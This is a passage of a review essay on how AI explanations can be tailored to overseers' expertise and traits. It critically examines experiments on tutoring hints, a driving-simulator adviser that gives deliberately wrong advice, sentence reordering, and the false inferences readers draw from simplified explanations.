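The bigger problem for oversight is that all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored 100%. In the accuracy formula from the first section, p is 1, so the term for rejecting wrong advice disappears. The arrows made non-specialists more willing to accept good advice, but might have made them equally willing to accept bad advice. In a previous study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject incorrect advice, and the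 researchers suspect the participants in this one would have failed too.

More recently, *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reported interviews with 16 people who regularly worked with decision-support systems, including six physicians, two of them radiologists. The physicians made the final decision themselves and needed explanations that helped them verify the AI's suggestion. Bankers whose software approved or refused loans needed explanations they could pass on to customers. A physician can verify a suggestion only if the explanation contains something she can compare with the patient or the image, which is a reason to be careful about shortening explanations for experts. However, the study didn't measure whether people caught more errors when they got the explanations they said they needed.

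### How a system could learn a person's expertise

When people rate their own expertise, their answers also reflect their confidence. Schaffer and colleagues separated the two in a 2019 experiment with 529 participants, reported in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*. Participants played the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which a group shares a restaurant bill. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone is worse off if they all do. An assistant called the Dining Guru advised the players. The researchers recorded how familiar players said they were with the task, measured their expertise separately, and examined how each related to following the advice. They argue that explanations may need to suit a user's self-confidence and allow for errors by the system. A confident novice and a modest expert might describe themselves the same way but need opposite treatment. Familiarity with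 a problem can also change how much people trust a wrong answer, as a later section discusses.

Li and colleagues relied mainly on job roles. They asked experts what an average person in each role would know about each part of the platform, and treated every participant as average for their role. This takes little effort, but the researchers acknowledge that two people with the same role and experience may know quite different things. Wrong assumptions about what individuals knew could be one reason novices thought the tailored answers fitted them worse.

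They also looked for signs of expertise in how people write. In 1,198 earlier queries, experts used more jargon and longer sentences than intermediate users, and a language model rated their expertise higher. The differences were statistically significant but too small to classify individuals with much confidence. On a scale where 0 means novice, 1 intermediate and 2 expert, the model's ratings averaged 0.53 for experts' queries and 0.43 for intermediate users' queries.

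During the exam, the pattern reversed. Novices' queries were longer than experts' (averaging 20.1 against 10.8 on the length measure), contained more jargon, and received higher expertise ratings (0.67 against 0.44). The novices didn't know how to break the questions down, so they often repeated the exam's wording despite being told not to. A system that inferred expertise from their queries could have mistaken them for experts and given them short, technical answers. Overseers could easily cause the same error, because a trainee who doesn't understand an AI's report will probably paste part of it into her question, and the system will then infer her expertise from the AI's vocabulary.

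What people do may be more informative than the words they use. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who spent 30 minutes working with an AI agent that wrote and ran code to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had actually left, so the professionals had to create a substitute for that outcome. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model's accuracy was impressive but meaningless.

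People with more data-science expertise more often divided the task into steps, directed the agent's method and challenged its results. Novices more often pasted in the whole brief, let the agent decide and checked the result superficially. Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise was "relatively legible" in these interactions. Trust in AI was harder to infer, because a trusting expert might supervise the agent closely when the data were unfamiliar, while a sceptical novice might delegate work she couldn't do herself. Novices also overestimated how involved they would stay, by about one point on average on a five-point scale, while experts' estimates were almost exactly right.

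The published results allow a rough test of a classifier, though the researchers didn't build one. Four participants gave the agent critical guidance when they reviewed its work, and all four were experts. A rule that labelled anyone who gave such guidance an expert, and everyone else a novice, would have been right about 16 of the 20 people, compared with 12 if everyone were labelled a novice. The rule would probably do worse on new people, since it comes from the same data, and a person has to read nearly a whole session to apply it. The expertise scores were also self-reported.

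Its only mistakes would be to label four experts as novices. Three of them pasted in the brief, delegated the work and reviewed it superficially, as many novices did. One said that he never verifies thousands of lines of code. Even a correct label wouldn't have shown how closely someone was checking. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 submitted one with the circular substitute, and none of them noticed, although four were experts.

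A person's expertise also varies by subject. A radiologist may need no help reading a scan but a lot of help interpreting the AI's confidence score. A system that correctly identified her as an expert on scans might still leave out the explanation of the score. A system could make finer distinctions by using stored records of what each person knows, and a later section describes a proposal that uses such records.

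### The cost of misjudging expertise

Suppose an AI finds no bleeding on a head scan, and its full report notes that it analysed slices five millimetres thick. A neuroradiologist would know that a small bleed is easier to miss on thick slices, and might order thinner ones. But if the system treats her as a novice and tells her only that it found no bleeding, she loses a detail that she could have checked. A trainee who receives the full report meant for an expert wouldn't know what to do with that detail. Either of them might approve the scan and miss a bleed.

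The trainee is more likely to recover from the mistake, though, because she can see that the report contains something she doesn't understand and ask about it. The expert has no reason to ask about a note she has never seen. The simplified version may even reassure her, because it is clear and contains nothing she would dispute.

How sure should a system be before it simplifies? Let q be the probability that the user is an expert, E the harm from giving an expert the novice version, and N the harm from giving a novice the expert version. If correct matches do no harm, the expert version has the lower expected harm when

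q × E > (1 − q) × N, or equivalently q > N / (E + N).

If depriving an expert of detail is as harmful as giving a novice the expert version, the system should use the more likely label. If it is four times as harmful, the system should show the expert version to anyone with more than a 20% chance of being an expert. In Ma and colleagues' study, 16 people looked like novices because they gave no critical guidance, but four of them (25%) were experts. That is above the 20% threshold, so everyone should get the expert version and there is no reason to classify people.

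A system can make both mistakes less harmful by keeping the same facts in both versions and changing only which ones it shows first. The neuroradiologist would see the short summary with the slice thickness one click away, and the trainee could open a definition beside the technical term. If the system misjudged an overseer's expertise, she could still get the information she needed, but only if she clicked to see it.

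## Explanations for people who tend to skip them: a tutoring experiment

Some people rarely click to see an explanation, even one that would help them. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tailored only the delivery of explanations for such people, by opening them automatically. They tested this on students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. An earlier study had suggested that students low in need for cognition pay less attention to explanations, and that students low in conscientiousness learn more when they have them.

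### The tutor and its six pages

Both studies used the ACSP applet, a tutoring program from the University of British Columbia that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, each variable has a list of possible values, and constraints limit which values can go together. For example, exam A must be on Monday, and exam B can be on Monday or Tuesday but not the same day as A. The algorithm checks this constraint and deletes Monday from B's list. Students can run the algorithm step by step, choose which constraint to check next, or let the applet solve the problem.

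The applet tracks what students do. Its designers had sorted 110 earlier students into two groups by their behaviour and how much they learned, then extracted rules that distinguish the groups. Frequent use of the reset button, for instance, is typical of students who learn little. When a student's actions fit the low-learning group, the applet gives her a hint, such as to reset less often. In an earlier trial with 19 students in each group, those who received hints followed about 73% of them and learned more than those who received none.

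A button below each hint opens a six-page explanation. Three pages cover why the student got the hint, why the applet predicted she was learning little, and where its rules came from. The other three show how the applet calculated her score, chose the hint and ranked it against other hints.

### The study behind the tailoring

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues recruited 72 students to test whether these explanations helped. The applet gave 25 students no hints because it classified them as not needing any. Of the rest, 30 could open the explanations and 17 received hints without explanations. Six of the 30 never opened an explanation, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

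The experiment measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved between a test before the session and one after it. A student who rose from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.5, because she gained 30 of the 60 points available. The average gain was 0.49 with explanations and 0.45 without, with no detectable difference between them (p = .7). But students who read explanations trusted the hints more and rated them as more helpful, and more trust without more learning would be a bad result for an overseer.

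The researchers then tested eleven traits, one at a time, to see whether any changed the effect of explanations on learning. Only conscientiousness did (p = .035). Students low in it learned more with explanations than without, while students high in it learned less. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow a hint anyway, whereas others need a reason to. They also raise the possibility of withdrawing explanations from highly conscientious students.

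Tailoring requires this kind of crossover, but the evidence for it here is weak. Eleven independent tests would have about a 43% chance of producing at least one significant result even if there were no real effects. Only two of the questionnaire's ten items measured conscientiousness. Excluding the six students who ignored the explanations also made the groups less comparable, since the group without explanations presumably included people who would have ignored them.

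Among the 24 students who opened an explanation, those who scored high on need for cognition looked at it for longer (p = .008). This doesn't show that low scorers would have learned more if they had read more. In loan decisions, Cau and Spano found no link between need for cognition and accuracy.

### Opening the first page automatically

In the tailored version, the first page of the explanation opened beside every hint. If a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a box appeared with reasons to read it and a prompt to confirm that she still wanted to close it. The researchers chose 27 seconds because it was the median time students high in need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

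Bahel and colleagues had also considered stopping students from closing the hint for a short time, but students in a pilot preferred the automatic page. Its explanation was more prominent than the hint, so students in the pilot read it first and got confused. The researchers then made the hint easier to see and added a sentence saying what the other window was for.

The main experiment had 39 students, all below the earlier study's median on both traits. The researchers screened them with questionnaires, so the applet didn't have to detect anyone's traits. They gave 23 students the tailored version and 16 the original, in which students had to click to see an explanation. Three students in the tailored group never received a hint, which left 20 in that group.

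| | Tailored delivery | Original delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 20 | 16 |
| Students who read past the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Attention to explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The attention figures come from an eye-tracker, and the learning gains exclude one outlier from each group.

The automatic page probably produced most of the effect. Ten students saw the box, and seven of them dismissed it. The other three stayed for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds. Four of the seven who dismissed it had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, so staying would have meant rereading partly familiar text.

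Students with the tailored version also rated their understanding of why they received hints more highly (p = .04). These ratings measure perceived understanding, which was unrelated to tested understanding in Nimmo and colleagues' study.

Students with the tailored version tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting than students with the original version did, although neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven, because only students who had chosen to open an explanation rated the original version. Six students in the tailored group gave high ratings for confusion and distraction. Two of them found the explanations too wordy, two thought the hints were unimportant, and two said the windows appeared too often. The explanation also covered part of the problem students were trying to solve.

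### A very large effect from about a minute of reading

Students with the tailored version learned more than students with the original, by 2.9 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen student from the tailored group would have a higher gain than one from the original group about 98% of the time. The sample was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.9 to 3.8 standard deviations.

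It is harder to see how the tailoring could have had such a large effect. It added about 27 seconds of reading per hint. Students in the earlier study who could open explanations received 2.6 hints on average, and at that rate the tailoring would add little more than a minute of reading to a session of up to two and a half hours. The pages explain how the applet chooses hints, not the algorithm that the test covered. Students in the earlier study who opened the explanations viewed them for even longer, 38.5 seconds per hint, yet on average learned no more than students who had no explanations.

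The explanations could still have worked by persuading students low in conscientiousness to follow the hints, as Conati and colleagues proposed. If so, students with the tailored version should have followed more hints, and the applet can record whether they did.

The group with the original version gained only 0.2 on average, less than half the 0.45 that students in the earlier study gained with no explanations. Being low on both traits may explain some of this, but the group may also have been unusually weak, which would make the tailoring look more effective than it is.

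The scores within each group were also unusually similar, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The figures in the earlier study imply a standard deviation of about 0.33. Using that value, the same difference in learning would be about 1.5 standard deviations, which is still very large. A replication would probably find a smaller effect, but even a much smaller one could be worthwhile.

Bahel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.5 between attention to the explanations and learning, calculated across both groups. This adds little because the tailored group was higher on both measures. A correlation would therefore appear even if students who paid more attention learned no more than others in their own group.

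### Would the page have helped everyone?

Every participant was low on both traits, so the experiment can show that automatic opening helped these students, but not that it had to be tailored to their traits. The applet could open the page for everyone, unless that made some students learn less. The evidence that it might comes from the earlier result for highly conscientious students, but that was one positive result from eleven tests, and students in that study chose whether to open the explanation.

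Some evidence suggests that a better default would be enough. Bahel and colleagues asked the nine students who never opened the original explanation why they hadn't. Four saw no need for it, two wanted to concentrate on the problem, and three hadn't noticed the button. A more visible button might have helped those three, whatever their personalities.

Conati and colleagues summarise two studies of music recommendations that also fit this view. In the first, users had to click to see an explanation, and need for cognition changed how explanations affected their confidence in their playlists. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and the effect of the trait disappeared. Need for cognition may mainly determine who opens an explanation, so it would matter much less when everyone sees one.

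However, a default that suits most people could still harm some of them. In the earlier tutoring study, weaker readers found the hints more confusing when they had access to explanations, while stronger readers found them less confusing. A student could easily be both unconscientious and a weak reader. Her low conscientiousness would be a reason to open the page for her, but her weak reading would be a reason not to, so the applet would need a rule for which trait takes priority.

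The missing experiment would need fairly few students if the effect is nearly as large as it looks. If the automatic page improves learning by 1.5 standard deviations for students low on both traits and does nothing for students high on both, the calculation used earlier for interactions gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 60 students, divided equally among the four combinations of student type and version.

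### Two related studies and the search for a replication

Conati's talk slides, *Personalized XAI (Explainable AI)*, present this experiment and two others as evidence that personalised explanations work. Neither of the other two fills the gap.

Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, used a software tutor that teaches probability. Students choose whether to solve the next problem alone, work on it with the tutor or see a worked solution, but the tutor sometimes overrules them. After two problems, the tutor predicted from each student's behaviour, with 79% accuracy, whether she mainly wanted to learn as much as possible or to finish efficiently. It then gave her a one-sentence reason suited to the predicted goal. It might tell a student in the first group that solving the problem herself would reinforce her knowledge,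 and a student in the second group that solving it herself would help her learn more efficiently.

On test questions similar to those answered beforehand, the 39 students who received these reasons showed more learning than the 56 whom the tutor overruled without explanation (p = .031) and the 49 who made all the choices themselves (p = .023). But no group received the same reason regardless of attitude, although an earlier version of the tutor had such explanations, so the benefit may have come from getting any reason at all.

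This tailoring also changed what the explanations said. The tutor's policy was meant to maximise learning, whatever the student wanted, so a student given a reason about efficiency learns why she might like the decision but not the aim behind it. That may be harmless in a probability course, but an overseer needs the system's actual reason to judge whether it is a good one.

Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, tailored a music recommender's explanations to users' need for cognition, openness and musical sophistication. They varied how the explanations were delivered and how much detail they gave. According to Bahel and colleagues' summary, users with little musical sophistication preferred a single sentence, and those low in openness preferred a version with a bar chart. These results are about preference, and choosing songs is much easier than learning an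 algorithm.

No independent replication of the tutoring experiment seems to have appeared. The nearest thing to a second test of the conscientiousness result comes from Hostetter and colleagues, who used answers from 138 students to check whether any of the Big Five traits changed how their three versions affected learning. Extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism did, each with a p-value between .04 and .05, but conscientiousness did not significantly. Their explanations were very different from those in the tutoring experiment, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate, but it doesn't support the result that motivated the tailoring. *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* (2026) lists conscientiousness and need for cognition among the traits that learning systems could adapt to, but for conscientiousness it proposes adjusting the pace and deadlines.

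Research on automatic help in tutoring is not especially encouraging either. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of tutoring systems in American schools, found no statistically significant effect from hints that appeared automatically. Critics of such hints argue that they interrupt pupils' thinking. But pupils who are poor at managing their own learning may misuse help on request by clicking through to the answer. Explanations of hints may work differently from the hints themselves.

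### From students to overseers

Students who follow a good hint learn more, so students in this experiment could learn more just by being persuaded to follow hints. An overseer also has to notice when advice is bad. The applet sometimes gives bad advice too, because its model of students classified only 84% of them correctly in an evaluation. But the experiment measured reading, learning and opinions, not whether students with the automatic page were better at recognising a hint they didn't need.

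Tailoring delivery removes no information, so a mistake about an overseer's traits leaves her with little more to do than close a page. But she may miss something if she reads only the page that opens. In one example that Conati and colleagues give, a student's actions matched none of the rules for high learning and, by weight, only about 31% of those for low learning. An overseer might consider that weak evidence for a prediction of low learning. The first page gives the prediction without these figures, which are two pages further on, and six of the 20 students in the tailored group never went past the first page. No page explained how the applet grouped students and extracted its rules, because the designers wanted to keep the explanation manageable.

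Overseers may also see far more explanations than these students did. Graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops spent about 15 seconds per answer, so a box that questioned anyone who left within 27 seconds would make no sense there. Even in the tutoring experiment, students mostly spent 5 to 40 seconds on the first page the first three times it appeared, but 5 seconds or less the next three times. This was partly sensible, since most of the page stays the same from one hint to the next. But a reader who has learned to skip the page will also miss its last sentence, the only one that names the action that triggered the hint.

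Bahel and colleagues suggest that when a student's attention declines, the applet could go back to showing explanations only on request. This would annoy students less, but in oversight it would hide the explanation just as the overseer stopped checking.

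## Preferred explanations and helpful explanations: a driving-simulator experiment

The tutoring experiment tailored only whether an explanation opened and didn't test whether students could recognise a bad hint. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tailored the kind of explanation people saw and measured how often they accepted wrong advice. Their paper, first presented in 2024, reports two studies. The first compared three kinds of explanation, and the second compared ways of choosing among them for each person, including simply showing people the kind they liked.

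### An adviser that is wrong three times in ten

Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a small city. At each intersection the car stopped, an adviser suggested a direction and explained why, and the participant chose which way to go. A map showed participants their position and destination but not the roadblocks. The adviser knew where the roadblocks were, so participants had good reason to rely on it.

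About 30% of the suggestions pointed the opposite way from the best route. The explanations for these suggestions cited something irrelevant, such as the weather, the radio or rush-hour traffic, whereas a good suggestion might be to turn left because of construction on the right. The researchers taught participants this rule beforehand and told them to do the opposite of any suggestion with an irrelevant reason.

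The explanations came in three kinds. A language explanation was a single sentence. A feature map coloured the parts of the road view that had supposedly influenced the adviser, and a coloured sky meant the advice was bad. A decision tree was a flowchart with the path to the suggestion highlighted. An irrelevant question, such as one about the weather, made the advice bad only if it was on that path, so the participant had to follow the path rather than just look for the word "weather".

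### What people liked and what helped them

In the first study, 30 people with an average age of 24 completed two practice drives and then three drives with each kind of explanation. They liked language best, feature maps second and decision trees least (p < .001 for all differences). Language also led to less over-reliance than feature maps (p = .002), so on average people's favourite kind of explanation was also a good one for them.

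Participants' other preferences were a worse guide to which explanations helped them. They preferred maps to trees, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with trees than with either maps (p < .001) or language (p = .001), after adjusting for their total number of mistakes. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. Trees also took longer to read. This didn't penalize participants, because the clock stopped while they were deciding, but an overseer with only seconds for each decision wouldn't have the extra time.

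Silva and colleagues also grouped participants by their favourite kind of explanation and found no sign that each group performed best with its favourite. This is a weak test, since most people preferred language explanations and the other groups must have been small. But Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) found a similar mismatch in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, where untrained participants preferred language explanations but predicted an AI's behaviour better with decision trees. One participant, a self-described visual learner, ignored a detailed text explanation and relied on first impressions from a video.

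*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability Preferences* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), an early report on 17 participants in the driving study, makes a stronger claim about individuals. It concludes that personalisation is crucial because no single kind of explanation is best for everyone. Five of the 17 accepted bad advice least often with a kind other than language, and eight did at least as well with another kind as with language. Some performed worst with the kind they liked best.

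Chance could produce the same pattern even if language were best for everyone. Suppose every driver accepts 10% of bad suggestions with language explanations and 20% with each of the other kinds, and receives nine bad suggestions with each kind. About 26% of drivers would still do best with maps or trees (the observed share was 29%), and about 57% would do at least as well with one of them as with language (the observed share was 47%). The researchers therefore can't tell which kind suits whom from so few decisions per person. They would need to test the same people again to see whether those who did best with maps did so a second time.

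### How the selection algorithm works

For the second study, Silva and colleagues built an algorithm that chooses which kind of explanation to give the driver at each intersection. It combines two sets of probabilities, one based on the driver's preferences and the other on how well she performs.

To learn what she likes, the adviser asks her after every intersection whether she would like more explanations of that kind. To learn how she performs, it records whether she took the best route. Both calculations depend mainly on negative results, meaning "no" answers or wrong turns, because pilot studies suggested that these were rarer and more informative than positive ones. For each kind of explanation, the algorithm calculates

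score = negative results × (total uses ÷ positive results).

It divides each score by the number of kinds with at least one negative result, then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, so each probability is proportional to exp(−score ÷ number of such kinds). A kind with more negative results therefore appears less often.

Suppose a driver has used each kind of explanation ten times and made two mistakes with language, five with maps and four with trees. All three kinds have negative results, so the algorithm divides each score by three.

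| Kind | Mistakes in 10 uses | Score | exp(−score ÷ 3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2 | 2.50 | 0.435 | 0.75 |
| Feature map | 5 | 10.00 | 0.036 | 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 6.67 | 0.108 | 0.19 |

The last column is her performance distribution, d_T. The same calculation with her "yes" and "no" answers gives her preference distribution, d_P. The algorithm then mixes the two:

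d_B = λ × d_P + (1 − λ) × d_T.

The weight λ depends on a neural network that uses information such as the driver's position, her destination and the nearest roadblock to estimate the probability that she will choose each direction. The network also stores a set of numbers for each driver and updates them as she drives, which makes it a simple user model. If her most likely choice is the best direction, λ is the probability of that choice. If it is a wrong turn, λ is one minus that probability. The driver therefore gets the explanations she prefers when she is likely to choose correctly, but those that help her perform better when she is likely to make a mistake.

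Suppose the driver in the example likes maps, and her preference distribution gives them a probability of 0.70. If the network estimates a 90% chance that she will turn the right way, λ is 0.9 and the chance of showing her a map is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.06, or about 0.64. If it estimates an 80% chance that she will turn the wrong way, λ is 0.2 and the chance of a map falls only to about 0.19, even though maps are the kind of explanation she does worst with.

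When three directions are open, the formula for λ can give more weight to the preferences of a driver who is less likely to choose correctly. If the network assigns 40% to the correct direction and less to each of the others, λ is 0.4. If it assigns 40% to a wrong direction and 35% to the correct one, λ is 0.6. Setting λ to the predicted probability of the correct direction would fix this.

The score also increases with use, even if the error rate stays the same. A driver who made 6 mistakes in 30 uses of language explanations and 2 in 5 uses of each other kind would have an error rate of 20% with language and 40% with the others. But her score for language would be the worst of the three, and the performance distribution would give her language explanations only about 11% of the time. The adviser rotated through all three kinds while collecting initial data on each driver, so the counts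 began roughly equal, but they could diverge later. Using error rates would avoid this problem, though it would require a way to handle kinds the driver had rarely seen.

### Sixty drivers and five ways of choosing

Some participants in the first study had memorised the correct explanations instead of learning the rule. Before the second study, Silva and colleagues therefore increased the number of possible sentences from 6 to 47, enlarged the tree and varied the brightness of the maps. None of the 12 people who piloted the new versions managed to memorise them.

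The second study had 60 new participants. Each used the balanced algorithm for three drives and one of four alternatives for another three, in random order. The first alternative chose explanations from the preference distribution only, the second chose from the performance distribution only, the third chose at random, and the fourth always used language. The table gives the reported p-values for each comparison with the balanced algorithm.

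| Alternative | People | Over-reliance | Ratings during the drives | Perceived fit to preferences, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | Lower with balanced (.018) | Lower with balanced (.020) | No significant difference (.117) |
| Random | 12 | Lower with balanced (.033) | No significant difference (.317) | Higher with balanced (.036) |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference (.146) | No significant difference (.108) | No significant difference (.959) |
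| Always language | 12 | No significant difference (.869) | No significant difference (.206) | No significant difference (.825) |

The first row matters most for oversight. Giving people the explanations they liked earned better ratings but led them to accept more bad advice. They also took more unnecessary steps to reach the destination (p = .038). The test statistics imply that eight of the nine people whose ratings differed between the two methods gave preference-only better ratings, and that all six whose over-reliance differed accepted more bad advice with it. A system that learned only from on-the-spot ratings would have moved towards the more harmful explanations. Developers who train explanations on an overseer's approval run the same risk.

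People may have changed their minds once they had seen the results. When participants described after the drives how well each method had suited their preferences, preference-only seemed to do worse than the balanced algorithm, though not significantly. Performance-only got very positive descriptions even though it ignored preferences. Silva and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about reaching the destination than about getting the explanations they had asked for. Drivers who take a wrong turn soon meet a roadblock, but a loan officer who approves a bad loan may not find out for years, so she would have less chance to revise her preferences.

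The evidence for lower over-reliance is modest. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about .036 against preference-only and .066 against random choice, and only the first would be significant at the usual .05 level. Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons on over-reliance. The finding that preference-only did more harm is plausible and fits Tambwekar and Gombolay's result, but it comes from 12 people. Silva and colleagues estimate that they would have needed over 60 participants to detect the difference in perceived fit in that comparison alone, and over 240 for the whole study.

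### Tailoring, or just more language?

The balanced algorithm probably showed language explanations more often than random choice did, because language had worked best for most people in the first study and the algorithm favours whatever leads to fewer mistakes. Its advantage over random choice could therefore come entirely from showing everyone more language, rather than from matching explanations to individuals.

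The main test of tailoring is whether it beats giving everyone language explanations, and the balanced algorithm showed no advantage in that comparison. If anything, the ranks behind the over-reliance result slightly favoured language. Silva and colleagues infer from the lack of a significant difference that the algorithm will do as well as the best single kind of explanation in a new setting. With 12 people, however, the study could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter. To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers need to set a maximum acceptable difference beforehand and test enough people to rule out anything larger.

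The algorithm also did not do significantly better than the performance-only method on any reported measure, including how well people felt the system had suited them. Adding people's preferences therefore brought no detectable benefit, and the simpler performance-only method would be a reasonable default until a larger study finds otherwise.

Silva and colleagues make a better case for using the algorithm to find a good explanation when nobody knows in advance which kind is best. It could start with several kinds and drop those that lead to mistakes, without a separate study first. It could also help the occasional person who can't use the most popular kind, such as someone who struggles with written language. But the first study needed only 30 people to identify language as a good choice, so an organisation with many overseers might find a short trial cheaper than tracking everyone individually.

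### What the simulator made easy

The algorithm needs access to the right answers, because it uses the best route to count a driver's mistakes and the best next turn to set λ. In the simulator, a route planner supplied both, and the adviser's wrong suggestions were deliberate. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be hard to get outside the laboratory. When a radiologist checks an AI's report on a scan, for instance, the hospital doesn't already know whether the scan shows a bleed.

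Part of the method could still be used when the correct answers aren't yet known. A hospital could estimate each radiologist's performance distribution from old scans with confirmed diagnoses, or from test cases mixed in with her normal work. It couldn't calculate λ for a new scan, but it could use a substitute, such as giving preferences less weight whenever the AI is unsure or a mistake would be dangerous. The experiment provides no evidence for either the estimates or the substitute, and the substitute would fail if the AI were confidently wrong.

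The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, which guaranteed that every bad suggestion came with a visible clue. Real explanations may not include one. For example, an AI that misses a bleed may give a sensible reason for finding the scan normal. Participants in the simulator checked explanations against a rule they had just learned, which is much easier than judging whether a plausible reason is true. Language may also have worked well because an odd word in a sentence is easier to notice than a coloured patch of sky, so maps might have worked better with a different clue.

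Some over-reliance had little to do with understanding. Silva and colleagues observed that participants sometimes followed advice they recognised as bad, because the direction looked right and they hoped it would work this time. A driver whose destination was just to the left, for instance, might turn left despite an explanation she knew was faulty. A clearer explanation wouldn't have helped her, because she already had the information she needed. Sterz and colleagues would probably call this a failure of self-control rather than of epistemic access. An employer might do better to require a second confirmation before such a decision.

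### Changing only the order of the sentences

In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) avoided several of these problems by changing only the order of an explanation's sentences. They learned from each person's writing how she interprets information, so they did not need to know her preferences or have a record of her mistakes.

The 122 participants each read about four everyday choices, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service, and wrote down how they interpreted each situation. Every description contained six types of information, including price, travel and availability. Software estimated which types each person mentioned, how prominently, and which ones she mentioned together. It then ordered the information in a new explanation for her from most to least prominent, and moved the two types she most often combined next to each other. This last step changed the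 order for only 28 people, so prominence alone determined the order for most participants.

Participants then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. The sentences followed the order from the participant's own profile in one explanation, the order from another participant's profile in a second, and an order based on the average of everyone else's profiles in a third. For the fourth, a language model chose the order using the participant's profile and the new situation. After each explanation disappeared, participants answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a single fact and one that required combining facts.

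| Order based on | Correct answers | Top rating for perceived understanding | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average of the others | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model's choice | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

Comprehension was higher with a person's own profile than with each of the three alternatives (p < .001 for all). The advantage over another participant's profile can't come from some orders being better for everyone, because each profile also served once as someone else's. Both conditions therefore used the same set of profiles and differed only in who received which. This is some of the clearest evidence that tailoring the form of an explanation can improve tested understanding without removing any facts.

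The improvement is surprisingly large for a change in the order of six short sentences that people viewed for about 40 seconds. It needs an independent replication, ideally one that includes a fixed order chosen by a careful writer for all readers. None of the study's four orders was of this kind, so the tailored order might have no advantage over good editing. No condition ordered the sentences by what participants said was important to them, so the experiment can't show whether the profile was a better guide than stated preferences. The questions also tested memory, not only understanding, while an overseer can usually look at the explanation again.

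Participants were no more likely to accept a recommendation when they understood its explanation better, and the study found no reliable effect of order on acceptance (p = .795). For an overseer, this result is better than one where explanations increase agreement without increasing understanding. But none of the recommendations was designed to be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether participants who understood the explanations better would have rejected more bad advice.

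Ordering by past prominence could also work against an overseer who has a blind spot. If a radiologist rarely mentions slice thickness in her reports, the method would put it near the end of every explanation, and she might stop reading before she reached it if she were tired. A useful test would place the only sign of an AI error in the type of information that each participant usually mentions least.

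## Easy explanations and what readers wrongly infer from them

Simplifying an explanation for a less expert or overloaded reader, unlike reordering it, usually removes some of its facts. The reader may fill the gap with a guess and mistake it for part of the explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (*International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how often people do this.

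### What four explanations stated and left open

The participants were 200 people in the UK, recruited online, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The system was a decision tree for half of them and a logistic regression for the rest. A logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Both models are simple enough to explain with perfect accuracy, so a false explanation couldn't have caused any misunderstanding.

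Every participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. A feature-importance chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall. A decision surface was a coloured map of how one patient's prediction would change if two of her measurements varied and the others stayed the same. A counterfactual was a single sentence stating, for instance, that the patient would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30. The model architecture explanation showed the entire model as a tree or as equations with a table of weights.

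For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
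| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance at recognising an open question on three of the four explanations.

Participants also seldom distinguished statements the explanation left open from those it settled. They chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 out of eight answers. Combined with the estimates above, this implies that they chose it for about 28% of the open statements and about 19% of the settled ones, which is a d′ (the discrimination measure from the first section) of only about 0.3.

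### One chart worked through

One of the feature-importance charts described a logistic regression that predicted diabetes. Its bars showed that the model used all seven measurements and relied most on glucose. Participants could not tell from the chart whether the open statement, that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase her predicted risk, was true.

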